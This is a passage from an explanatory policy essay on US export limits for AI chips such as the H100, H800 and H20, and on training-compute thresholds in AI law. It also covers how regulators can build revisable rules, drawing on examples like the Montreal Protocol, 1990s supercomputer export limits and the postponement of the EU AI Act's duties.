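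Some summaries, including the one from CSIS, report that BIS lowered the speed limit from 4,800 to 1,600. In fact it kept 4,800 and added lower limits that depend on density. For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the 2023 rule has three levels:

| Treatment of sales to China | TPP and performance density |
|---|---|
| Full licence, which BIS will usually refuse | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more |
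| Notice to BIS 25 days ahead, with a chance of refusal | TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 with density from 1.6 to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 to 5.92 |
| No control under these limits | Everything else |

A chip now needs a full licence if its total processing performance (TPP) reaches 4,800, regardless of its interconnect bandwidth or performance density. To avoid the licence, a manufacturer must bring the chip below every threshold in the top row, and cannot only cut the feature that is cheapest to reduce.

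Dropping the link test brought back the problem of gaming chips, so BIS exempted chips that companies neither design nor market for data centres. If such a chip has a TPP of 4,800 or more, exporters only have to give notice. CSET cites the RTX 4090, an Nvidia gaming card that needs this notice for export to China. Officials judge what a chip is for by how the company advertises it and whether it has features that only a data centre would use.

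BIS said it wanted the exemption to keep the new limits from catching more and more non-data-centre chips in future. Gaming chips get faster with every generation, so without adjustment an ageing limit on speed would eventually cover ordinary consumer products.

### The sums for four Nvidia chips

NVIDIA's data sheet gives the H100 a speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, but an asterisk marks this as the speed with "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips half of the numbers because they are zero. Under the rules, only the speed without the shortcut counts, which is half as much. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, lists it as 1,979 trillion. The H100's TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. With an area of 814 square millimetres, its density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4.

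Nvidia specifies 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers for the A100, or 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Both give a TPP of 4,992. These figures are also consistent with a white paper in which Nvidia describes the H100 as three times as fast as the A100 on 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek mentions cuts only to the H800's links and 64-bit speed, so the H800 has the same TPP as the H100.

Nvidia made the H20 for China after the 2023 limits came out. Tom's Hardware, a computer hardware site, lists its speed as 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. The H20 is a cut-down version of the H100 that uses the same silicon, so its area is also 814 square millimetres and its density is about 2.9.

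| Chip | TPP | Density | Links (gigabytes per second) | 2022 limits | 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | No control | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No control | No control |

Under the 2022 limits, the A100 needed a licence and the H800 did not, although the H800 was more than three times as fast at calculating. The 2023 limits corrected this. The H20 would not have needed a licence under the 2022 limits either, because its speed is below 4,800.

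### The H20 and the importance of memory

The H20 narrowly avoids even the requirement to give notice. Its TPP is 32 points, or 1.3%, below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is about 9% below the 3.2 threshold. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter, described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures. Heim told ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* that this was the typical game, in which new chips "get created right below those lines".

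The chip's large area helped keep its density below the limit, because the rule divides TPP by the whole area of the silicon, including the parts that Nvidia had disabled. If Nvidia had made an equally fast chip with an area of 740 square millimetres or less, its density would have been at least 3.2 and exporters would have had to give notice. The test was meant to catch efficient chips, so Nvidia benefited from using silicon wastefully.

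Nvidia also improved features that the rule no longer measured or had never measured. It restored the link speed to 900 gigabytes per second, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*. It gave the H20 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on the H100, and a memory speed of 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35.

The extra memory speed matters because a language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each fills 70 gigabytes. The H100 can read it about 48 times per second (3,350 ÷ 70) and the H20 about 57 times (4,000 ÷ 70), so for a single conversation the H20 is about 19% faster. SemiAnalysis put the H20's advantage over the H100 in running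 language models at more than 20%.

That advantage depends on how many people are using the chip. A chip handling several conversations together can read the parameters once for all of them, but it has to do the arithmetic separately for each. This model needs about 140 billion operations per token, so the H20 can produce at most roughly 2,100 tokens per second. The H100 passes that figure once it is handling about 45 conversations together. For a busy service with short conversations, the H100 is still much better.

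Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, have made memory speed more important. They write many more tokens per question, and for each new token the chip has to reread stored data about the whole conversation so far. Because this data is different for every conversation, handling many conversations together does not reduce the reading needed for each one, so memory speed still matters in a busy service. Much of training now also consists of writing tokens, because developers improve these models by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the successful attempts.

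When BIS set its 2023 limits, about a year before OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, it was mainly concerned with chips for training. The revised limits worked fairly well for that purpose. The H20 does arithmetic 6.7 times more slowly than the H800 it replaced, so a Chinese company needed almost seven times as many chips to get the same calculating speed for a conventional training run. But the limits did not measure memory, which matters for running models, and running models became more valuable while the limits were in force. According to the Lawfare podcast, Biden administration officials argued fiercely about the H20 but allowed its sale throughout their time in office, and BIS began to require licences for it only in 2025.

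CSIS lists the neglect of memory speed among the technical gaps in the 2023 rule. It is harder to say whether officials should have foreseen its importance. Engineers already knew in 2023 that memory speed limits how fast a model produces text, and SemiAnalysis pointed out the H20's strength before the chip went into mass production. But it was much less clear how much of AI's progress would come to depend on running models for longer.

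### Limits on the compute used in training

Some laws apply the threshold to the AI model instead of the chip. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, unless it persuades the European Commission that its model is an exception. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, uses a limit of 10^26 operations and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

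TPP measures the speed of one chip, while these limits apply to the total number of operations used in training, across all chips. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100s at 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers. Together they do about 4 × 10^18 operations per second, so they would reach the European limit in about 29 days and the Californian one in about 290.

Training compute was a good proxy for capability while most improvement came from larger training runs. A developer can estimate it from its plans before training starts. A limit based on compute also exempts the many small companies and university groups that could never afford that much. Training compute is harder for regulators to check than a chip's speed, because the developer holds the records and there is no public data sheet to compare them with.

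Compute becomes a less accurate proxy for ability over time, though. Heim told TBPN that training a system of a given quality keeps getting "vastly cheaper", and that DeepSeek's low costs had not surprised people who followed the trend. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every h months, a model that needs C operations today will need C × 2^(−t/h) after t months. The European limit is a tenth of California's, and compute needs fall to a tenth after about 3.3 halvings. If the halving time is a year, a model as capable as one that just reaches California's limit today could be trained at the European limit in about 40 months. If the halving time is eight months, this would take about 27 months.

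DeepSeek's V3 alarmed officials in Washington, though its estimated training compute was only about a third of the European limit and a thirtieth of the Californian one. The company reports that V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24, operations. DeepSeek built its reasoning model, R1, on V3 with comparatively little further training.

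The compute a model uses when it runs weakens these limits in another way. Both laws count later stages of training as well as the first, which covers some of the recent improvements, but neither counts the operations a model uses to answer questions. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European limit, and then let it work on each hard problem for an hour. That model might do better than one that was trained with twice as many operations but answers at once. Lawmakers could not easily fix this by adding the running compute to the total, because nobody knows before release how many people will use the model or how long they will let it run.

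As compute gets cheaper, more developers will also pass 10^25 with models well behind the best ones, just as gaming chips eventually pass a fixed speed limit. An old threshold can therefore miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones at the same time, and moving it would reduce one error but increase the other.

Testing what a model can do would address the concern more directly, but tests before release are unreliable. Training compute can still play a smaller role, as an easy first filter for deciding which developers have to test their models and report the results. Mistakes matter less there than in an export ban, because a developer just over the limit only has to do some extra paperwork and testing, while the maker of a chip just over the limit loses export sales.

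### A broad limit or a narrow one

The 2022 chip limits were deliberately narrow. The Biden administration called its approach a "small yard" with a "high fence", which meant strict controls on only the most advanced technology. CSIS says this allowed American companies to go on selling less advanced chips to China. CSET describes the 2023 update as a bigger yard with a higher fence.

A narrow limit does damage by letting some harmful products escape, while a broad one does damage by blocking harmless sales. The damage depends on how long officials take to correct the limit. Suppose a gap in a narrow limit does 60 units of damage a year until officials close it. A broad limit has no such gap, but it blocks harmless sales worth 20 units a year until officials exempt them, which takes a year. The broad limit therefore does 20 units of damage in total. The narrow limit does 60 if officials take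 a year to close the gap, but only 5 if they take a month. The two do equal damage at four months, so the narrow limit is the better choice if officials can close the gap sooner than that.

These numbers are invented, but they show why the difference between Heim's month and the year BIS took matters so much. Starting with a narrow limit in 2022 was defensible if BIS could fix it soon after Nvidia found a way around it, but much harder to defend if every fix would take a year, especially since BIS could not recall the H800s Nvidia sold in the meantime.

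Officials are also likely to hear sooner about a limit that is too broad than about one that is too narrow. A company that loses harmless sales has good reason to complain and bring evidence. BIS received 43 sets of comments on the 2022 rule, and many asked it to narrow or clarify the controls. A company that profits from a gap will keep quiet about it. This favours starting with a fairly broad limit and granting exemptions quickly, because the people who know most about the mistakes then have a reason to report them.

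Broad limits also cause serious problems. Companies ask for exemptions for products that could do harm as well as for harmless ones, and officials may not know enough to tell them apart. One commenter on the 2022 rule warned that firms without export lawyers would stop legal sales too, as a precaution. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's claim that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. American companies might not win back some of the lost sales even after the rule ends.

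The notice requirement in the 2023 rule was an attempt at a compromise. CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* calls it a "gray zone", aimed largely at chips like the A800 (a version of the A100 for China) and the H800. Chips in this zone are not important enough to ban outright, but BIS can review each one before it goes to China. A broad limit then does less harm to sellers of harmless products, who face a 25-day delay instead of losing the market. Companies still have an incentive to design around the rule, because the zone also has a lower limit, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below it.

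BIS could have set the limit even lower, but a company can design a chip to stay under any limit it knows in advance. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, tried to discourage this by warning that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line in a way that enabled China to do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". A threat like this covers features that nobody has yet thought to measure, such as the H20's memory. But exporters cannot plan around a limit that the government might move at any time, and the threat deters them only if they believe the government can act that fast. The H20 stayed on sale for more than a year after Raimondo's warning.

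## Writing a rule that can be changed later

Raimondo could threaten to restrict a new chip overnight because BIS can change its export controls without going back to Congress. Few regulators have that much freedom. When the European Union wanted to postpone some duties on AI companies in 2025, it had to pass a new law, which took effect six days before the old deadline. When lawmakers first write a rule, they largely settle how quickly the government can correct it and who can block the correction.

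### Interim rules, letters and temporary licences

Most American agencies must publish a draft rule, invite comments and answer them before the rule binds anyone. An interim final rule takes effect first, and the agency considers comments afterward. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual procedure, so BIS can decide whether to invite comments. Putting a rule into force before taking comments leaves buyers less time to stockpile, but BIS then learns of many of its mistakes only after the rule is in force. Calling a rule "interim" doesn't set a deadline for replacing it. BIS replaced its interim rule of October 2022 with another interim rule a year later, and it issued another in November 2026 for rented computing power.

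BIS can move faster still by writing to a single company. An "is informed" letter tells the company that it now needs a licence for a particular product, buyer or country, and the requirement takes effect when the letter arrives. In August 2022, six weeks before BIS published any limits, it used a letter to require Nvidia to get licences to sell the A100 and H100 to China. In October 2023 it published new limits that were to start on 17 November, then told Nvidia on 23 October that they already applied to its main data-centre chips. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo, a consultant and critic of the controls, describes similar letters to Nvidia, AMD and Intel in April 2025. They covered chips that BIS had previously let the companies sell, and BIS expected to refuse the licences.

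A letter is quick to write and can cover a chip that falls below every published limit. But it binds only the company that receives it. A rival with a similar chip can keep selling until it gets a letter too, and a company designing a new product cannot look up what BIS has told its competitors. Letters are therefore most useful as a stopgap while officials write a general rule, which is how BIS used them in 2022.

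A temporary general licence loosens a control for a fixed period by letting anyone who meets its conditions carry on a restricted trade without applying. BIS put one in the October 2022 rule so that companies from the United States and friendly countries could keep sending less sensitive items to factories in China until April 2023, while they rearranged their supply chains. Such a licence lets a government start with a broad control without disrupting as much harmless trade.

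A temporary exemption can be hard to end. When the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted the Chinese company Huawei in May 2019, it gave existing customers a 90-day licence to maintain their networks and phones. It extended the licence five times before letting it lapse in August 2020, almost 15 months after it began. Small American phone companies needed the extra time to replace Huawei equipment, but each extension made the next deadline less credible.

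### Delegated power to change a number

A legislature can keep control of a law's purpose and let an executive body update a number in the law. For example, Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change the Act's training-compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and add other indicators.

Under Article 97, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Commission must send each change to the European Parliament and to the Council, which represents the member governments. Either can block the change within three months or extend that period to six. If both say early that they have no objection, the change takes effect sooner. The Commission holds the power to make these changes for five years from August 2024, and the term renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also withdraw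 the power at any time, though changes already in force would stand.

Three to six months is fairly quick, even for AI. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, it falls by 16% in three months and by 29% in six. But the Commission can change only what legislators thought to delegate. They let it change the threshold but not the dates on which the Act's duties begin, so postponing those duties took a new law.

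### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

If a rule has an expiry date, its supporters have to find the votes to renew it, rather than its opponents having to find the votes to repeal it. This is valuable when a government fears that a rule will outlive its purpose, since a rule that it can drop is worth adopting on weaker evidence.

A rule can outlast its expiry date, however. The Export Administration Act of 1979, the main American law on export controls, had an expiry date, and Congress failed to renew the act in 1994 and again in 2001. Both times the president declared a national emergency and kept the controls in force under a different law. The second time, they stayed in force that way until 2018, when Congress passed the present act without an expiry date. An expiry date can also weaken a rule while it is in force, because a company facing high compliance costs may delay complying in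 the hope that the rule will soon expire.

A scheduled review is a milder device. Officials must reconsider the rule by a certain date, but it stays in force if they do nothing. The AI Act, for example, requires the Commission to keep the list of banned AI practices under review. In 2026 the EU added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission's own proposal didn't include this ban, so politicians responding to events acted before the reviewers did. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the ban among Parliament's additions and cites the spread of "nudification" apps.

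### Triggers, signposts and pathways

A trigger is evidence that sets off a change agreed in advance, the "if" in an "if-then" protocol. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* recommends that governments using AI set triggers, so that a certain ability or pattern of incidents automatically leads to tighter access controls, independent review or suspension. It also proposes reviews every three or six months. Nobody has yet tested this framework, but researchers in other fields have worked on triggers for longer.

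*Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Policy-Making* (Walker, Rahman and Cave, 2001) sets out a method for building later changes into a policy. Officials begin with a basic policy and a definition of success. They list the conditions the policy needs to succeed and the ways those conditions could fail. They act from the start against failures that are almost certain, and hedge against those that are only possible. They then choose signposts, which are the facts they will track to see whether the conditions still hold, and set a trigger for each signpost, which is the value at which they will respond.

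Walker and colleagues distinguish several responses. Officials can take a defensive action, which protects the basic policy without changing it, for instance by clarifying a definition, or a corrective action, which changes the policy. They can also take advantage of results that are better than expected. If the assumptions behind the whole policy have failed, they should start again.

BIS could have used this method in 2023. Its chip limits depended on training being the main use of compute that mattered. A suitable signpost would have been the share of leading AI companies' compute used to run models rather than train them, with a trigger at, say, one half. The corrective action would have been to add memory speed to the limits. Officials could then have agreed on what to do about chips like the H20 before Nvidia had any sales to lose. But somebody would have had to realise in 2023 that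 running models might become so important. Signposts help with weaknesses that officials can already imagine. To find others, officials need people who are free to look for problems beyond those already listed.

Haasnoot, Kwakkel, Walker and others (2013) extended the method in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways*, using water management in the Netherlands, where planners do not know how fast the sea will rise. Planners can still work out that a certain dike will be too low once the sea has risen by half a metre. Haasnoot and colleagues call this kind of threshold an adaptation tipping point, the condition under which an action stops meeting its aim. The condition is the same in every forecast, but a fast rise might bring it in 2050 and a slow one in 2090.

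Planners find the tipping point at which each possible action fails, then draw a map, like a metro map, of the actions that could follow. A route from one action to the next is called a pathway. Some cheap first steps leave many later pathways open, while others close them off, for example because houses now stand where a wider dike would have to go. Planners choose a first step with this in mind, then watch for signs that its tipping point is near.

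Planners have to respond before the tipping point arrives, because the next action takes time to prepare. The same reasoning applies to a chip limit that is meant to spare gaming chips. Let T be the limit, c the speed of the fastest gaming chip today and d the number of years that speed takes to double. Gaming chips will then reach the limit in d × log₂(T/c) years. If the fastest one is at a quarter of the limit and speeds double every two years, that will take four years. If officials need L years to change the limit, they should start when gaming chips reach T × 2^(−L/d). In this example, if the change takes one year, they should start when gaming chips reach about 71% of the limit, which would happen after three years.

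If gaming chips turned out to double in speed every year, they would reach the limit in two years, and officials would have to start at 50%. The growth rate is therefore worth tracking as a separate signpost. Under this formula, a slow legal procedure also forces officials to start revising a limit earlier, when they know less about where the new one should be.

### Planned adaptation in American regulation

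Few governments work this way. Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton each ordered federal agencies to re-examine their old rules. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, found that only Bush's 1992 order produced a public account of its results, and that even an adviser to the reform effort found it hard to identify specific changes. In 2002 the White House budget office asked the public which rules needed changing and received 71 nominations. It told agencies to defend 23 of those rules in writing, but two years later it had apparently abandoned the effort.

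McCray and colleagues wanted to know whether any American programmes did better. They counted a programme as planned adaptation only if it had committed in advance to reconsidering its policy from scratch and made a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review. They collected 32 initiatives that seemed promising, mostly in health, safety and the environment. Eleven came from a report by two government lawyers on the 1992 reviews, 12 came from asking lawyers, officials and others, and nine were government-wide efforts.

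More than half of the 32 failed a basic check of whether the agency had carried out the plan and changed more than minor requirements such as paperwork. Six failed because McCray and colleagues could not confirm that anyone had kept promises to review rules every two, three or five years. They dropped a few others for "changing without learning", because agencies had altered or scrapped rules without studying their effects. Several more were cases of "learning without changing". The highway safety agency, for instance, had published evaluations of its rules, but its staff knew of none that it had used to adjust a rule.

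Five programmes were left:

- The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews its health standards for six common air pollutants.
- The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident and recommends changes to the regulators.
- The Food and Drug Administration watches for side effects after a drug goes on sale.
- A scientific panel at the National Academies, an independent advisory body, updates recommended intakes of vitamins and other nutrients.
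- Another panel does the same for farm animals and pets.

Five out of 32 is 16%, but the share among all American rules must be far lower, because McCray and colleagues looked for programmes that seemed adaptive. Some of the five are also rather weak examples. McCray and colleagues call the old drug programme a weak form of planned adaptation, since busy doctors had little reason to report side effects. The nutrition panels had lost their regular funding and met only when somebody found sponsors.

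The air pollution programme is the best developed. In 1977 Congress required a scientific review of each standard every five years. EPA scientists summarise the research on a pollutant, and a committee of outside specialists checks the summary. Policy officials consider whether to change the standard only after that check. EPA has often missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued. But it has completed reviews for all six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others.

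For fine dust, the reviews changed the proxy as well as the threshold. EPA originally measured all airborne particles, which suited an earlier concern with visible black smoke. Research then linked illness mainly to smaller particles, so EPA switched to those under 10 micrometres across and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Chip limits needed the same kind of revision when memory became important, though EPA's took decades, from 1971 to 1997. Congress then gave EPA more money for research on fine dust than the agency had requested, and the National Academies helped guide a ten-year research programme meant to inform the coming reviews.

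Planned adaptation can respond to events instead of following a fixed schedule, as it does in aviation safety. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps investigators ready and sends them out after each accident. It has issued well over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have adopted more than 80% of them. Congress made it fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10 aircraft failed in flight and critics accused the regulator, among others, of resisting the board's advice. A comparable body for chips would examine each important new product as it came out, instead of waiting for an annual review.

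All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule, and the National Academies take part in four of them. In the major cases, the push for planned adaptation came from outside the agency. Congress designed the air quality reviews and strengthened the accident investigators. McCray and colleagues found no agency that had enthusiastically promoted planned adaptation for its own rules.

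The survey covers one country and is more than 15 years old, and it offers little evidence that the five programmes get better results than ordinary ones. It does suggest that a promise to review a rule achieves little unless somebody pays for the evidence and an outsider can force the review. Interest in the idea has since spread to newer technologies. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on a 2016 conference that applied it to self-driving cars and synthetic biology, among other fields.

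### The Montreal Protocol

McCray and colleagues mention the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as an international example of planned adaptation. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed it on 16 September 1987. It covered five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

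The science was still unsettled. Chemists had proposed in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, and in 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. But researchers disagreed about whether chlorine from CFCs or the movement of air caused the loss. Strong evidence for chlorine came from research flights over Antarctica in August and September 1987, too late for the negotiators to use. Governments also disagreed. The United States had asked for an eventual cut of about 95%, while the European Community preferred to cap production.

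Industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 20% below that level from mid-1993 and 50% below from mid-1998. Developing countries had ten more years to comply. These cuts would have slowed the build-up of chlorine in the upper atmosphere but not stopped it.

The treaty made up for this with a procedure for tightening its controls. Under Article 6, members reassess the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, after expert panels report on the science and available substitutes. Under Article 2, members can then "adjust" the size and timing of the cuts for chemicals that the treaty already covers. They try to reach consensus, but under the original text, two-thirds of those voting could decide if that failed, provided that they accounted for at least half of the members' total consumption of those chemicals. An adjustment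 binds every member, including those who voted against it, about six months after official notice, and national parliaments don't have to ratify it.

Adding a new chemical requires a full amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members used both procedures at a meeting in London in June 1990. The adjustment, which changed the goal for CFCs from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out by 2000, took effect in March 1991. The amendment, which added more chemicals, took effect only in August 1992. At a meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992, members moved up the CFC phase-out in industrial countries to the start of 1996.

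Within five years, members replaced a 50% cut due in 1998 with a total ban due in 1996. The simplified procedure helped by removing years of ratification, but other conditions were unusually favourable. A few companies made most CFCs, and some expected to profit from selling the substitutes. The scientific evidence also remained consistent. A treaty with the same voting rules might have achieved much less if the panels' findings had been ambiguous or if no substitutes had existed.

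Members were also able to agree on what they were trying to prevent. The United States and China have no such agreement about AI chips, so BIS cannot use the voting procedure for the chip controls. It could still adopt the regular assessments, the published expert reports, and the separate procedures for changing a number quickly and changing the scope slowly.

### American limits on supercomputers

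The United States had already spent years revising a speed limit on exported computers. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a forerunner of total processing performance. In the early 1990s they called any computer above 195 MTOPS a supercomputer. They raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994, but it was soon out of date too.

In October 1995 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four groups. China, Russia, India and about 50 others belonged to the third, where the limit depended on the buyer. Exporters needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS for a civilian buyer and above 2,000 for a military one. The administration relied on a study from Stanford University, which had estimated the speed below which computers were so common that controlling them was hopeless. Officials then raised the limits five times in two and a half years:

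| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in just over six years, doubling about every 16 months on average. But it did not change for almost four years and then had to catch up.

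Part of the reason was a scandal over Silicon Graphics, an American company that in 1996 sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence. Congress responded with a defence law in November 1997. It required exporters to notify the government before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a country in the third group, even for a civilian buyer, and required officials to inspect the machine after delivery. The president could raise the threshold only by sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days.

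Ordinary computers were overtaking the figure by 1999. The White House announced higher limits that July and could raise the licence limits within weeks, but the notification level stayed at 2,000 until January 2000, when it rose to 6,500. In the meantime Apple released the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer fast enough to exceed 2,000, and ran a television advertisement in which tanks surrounded the machine. On 1 February the White House announced that 6,500 was also too low, which started another 180-day wait.

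If ordinary computers improved as fast as the limits rose on average, they became about 29% faster during each wait. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000, which reduced that gain to about 9%.

The waiting period gave Congress time to examine a change it had good reason to distrust. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in 1998 that the Stanford study had not assessed how countries of concern might use faster computers for military purposes. This comes close to what McCray and colleagues call changing without learning. Officials knew ordinary computers had become faster and American companies were losing sales, but they had much less evidence about what the limits were preventing.

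Officials also kept the same proxy throughout the 1990s while it became less useful. Buyers could link many ordinary computers together to match the performance of a restricted one, so raising the limit for a single computer did not address this change. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office called the system ineffective. A fast procedure for changing the limit would have spared exporters some trouble, but it would not have helped officials see that they were measuring the wrong thing.

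### The postponement of AI Act duties

The EU had a different timing problem. Its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, imposes duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education or critical infrastructure. Companies must, for example, manage risks, control data quality and provide for human oversight. Lawmakers wrote these duties in general terms and left the technical detail to standards, but they fixed the dates when the duties would begin before anyone had written the standards.

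Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks each one against the law and can list it in the EU's official journal. A company that follows a listed standard is legally presumed to comply. Without a listed standard, a company has to work out for itself what the law's general terms require, and it may pay for changes that the eventual standard makes unnecessary.

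The standards ran late. Adam Leon Smith's newsletter attributes this to the complexity of the task, the need for agreement on a very large committee, and legal requirements that no existing international standard covered. To catch up, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on a draft if the earlier consultation went well, and to save the comments for the next version (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They called this an "exceptional and temporary measure", and it was similar to an interim final rule.

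In November the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing the duties, citing the missing standards and member states' delays in appointing national authorities. It would have replaced the fixed dates with a trigger. Once the Commission decided that adequate standards or guidelines were available, companies would have six or 12 months to comply, depending on the type of system. If the Commission made no decision, final dates would apply. Parliament and the Council rejected the trigger and kept only the final dates.

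| Type of high-risk system | Original start | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses named in the Act, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after a decision, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have safety rules | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after a decision, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

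The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* gives predictability and legal certainty as the reasons for fixed dates. The Council shared this concern, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The two institutions approved the final text in June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. In the eight months between the proposal and that date, companies were preparing for a deadline that would probably be postponed but was still legally in force.

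The trigger could only have made the duties start earlier than they now will. For the uses named in the Act, it would have done so only if the Commission had declared the standards ready before 2 June 2027, which was possible. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that one key standard, on quality management, became applicable on 14 October 2026. This was ten weeks after the original deadline, and other standards still had to follow.

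Parliament and the Council gave up a possible earlier start in exchange for certainty. This seems reasonable, because the trigger had two flaws. The Commission would have judged for itself whether the standards were adequate, so companies could have lobbied it to keep finding them inadequate. Companies also help write the standards, so tying the trigger to the standards' completion would have given some companies a reason to work slowly. The final dates would have limited both problems but not removed them. It would be better to choose a signpost that those who gain from delay cannot control.

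The new dates carry a similar risk to the old ones because the other standards could be late again. The European Union tells the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time, but this doesn't guarantee that they will be. The Commission also didn't publish an impact assessment comparing the options. It argued that the changes were technical and left no real alternatives to compare, but it could have compared a trigger with a fixed date.

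The postponement can also exempt some systems permanently. The duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they begin, unless the company later changes its design significantly. If one unit is sold before the duties begin, later units of the same design are exempt too. A hiring system that goes on sale in 2027 can therefore stay outside the rules for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

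### Investment and lobbying

The usual objection to changeable rules is that companies will spend money on lobbying instead of investing if the rules may change. *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Baker, Bloom and Davis, 2016) found that investment and employment fall in sectors exposed to government policy when policy uncertainty rises. The paper studied uncertainty in general, not rules with planned reviews, but its evidence makes the objection plausible. Sudden changes are also expensive. After the letter of April 2025, Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 chips and orders.

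Officials told McCray and colleagues that rewriting old rules was a luxury their budgets did not allow. Agencies also fear looking weak if they reverse themselves, and it can seem unfair to punish a company for breaking a rule that may soon disappear. McCray and colleagues suspect that many companies would prefer a badly designed rule that lasts to one that keeps upsetting their plans. Public-interest groups may dislike reviews because they have less money than companies to fight the same battle repeatedly.

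A rule that can change can still be predictable if lawmakers settle in advance which parts are open to revision, what evidence counts, who decides and how much notice companies get. An invented example shows how much notice alone can matter. A factory costs 100 to build and can sell its product for five years. It would earn 30 a year under the present rule and 10 under a stricter one. After one year the government will announce whether it is tightening the rule, and the company thinks there is a 60% chance that it will.

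Suppose first that a stricter rule would start at once. A company that builds now expects to earn 30 in the first year and then 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 120 = 72, for a total of 102 and a profit of 2. If it waits a year and builds only if the rule stays the same, it has four years left and expects a profit of 0.4 × (120 − 100) = 8, so it will wait.

Now suppose the law guarantees a year's notice. The company earns 30 in each of the first two years, whatever the government decides, and then expects 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 90 = 54. Its expected profit from building now is 114 − 100 = 14, while waiting is still worth 8, so it builds now. The government can still tighten the rule, and the chance that it will is still 60%, but the stricter rule would take effect a year later, so any harm it would have prevented in that year would still occur.

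Lobbying is harder to deal with, and every review is an opportunity for it. But companies also lobby against rules written as though they were permanent. The EU changed the AI Act's fixed dates after hearing from hundreds of companies and other groups. Rules change under pressure whether or not anyone has planned for it, so a planned change should be compared with an improvised one. In a planned review, an independent panel can publish its findings before the lobbying over the decision starts, so officials who want to ignore the evidence have to do so in public. The air quality reviews and the Montreal Protocol work roughly like this, though companies still influence the final decision.

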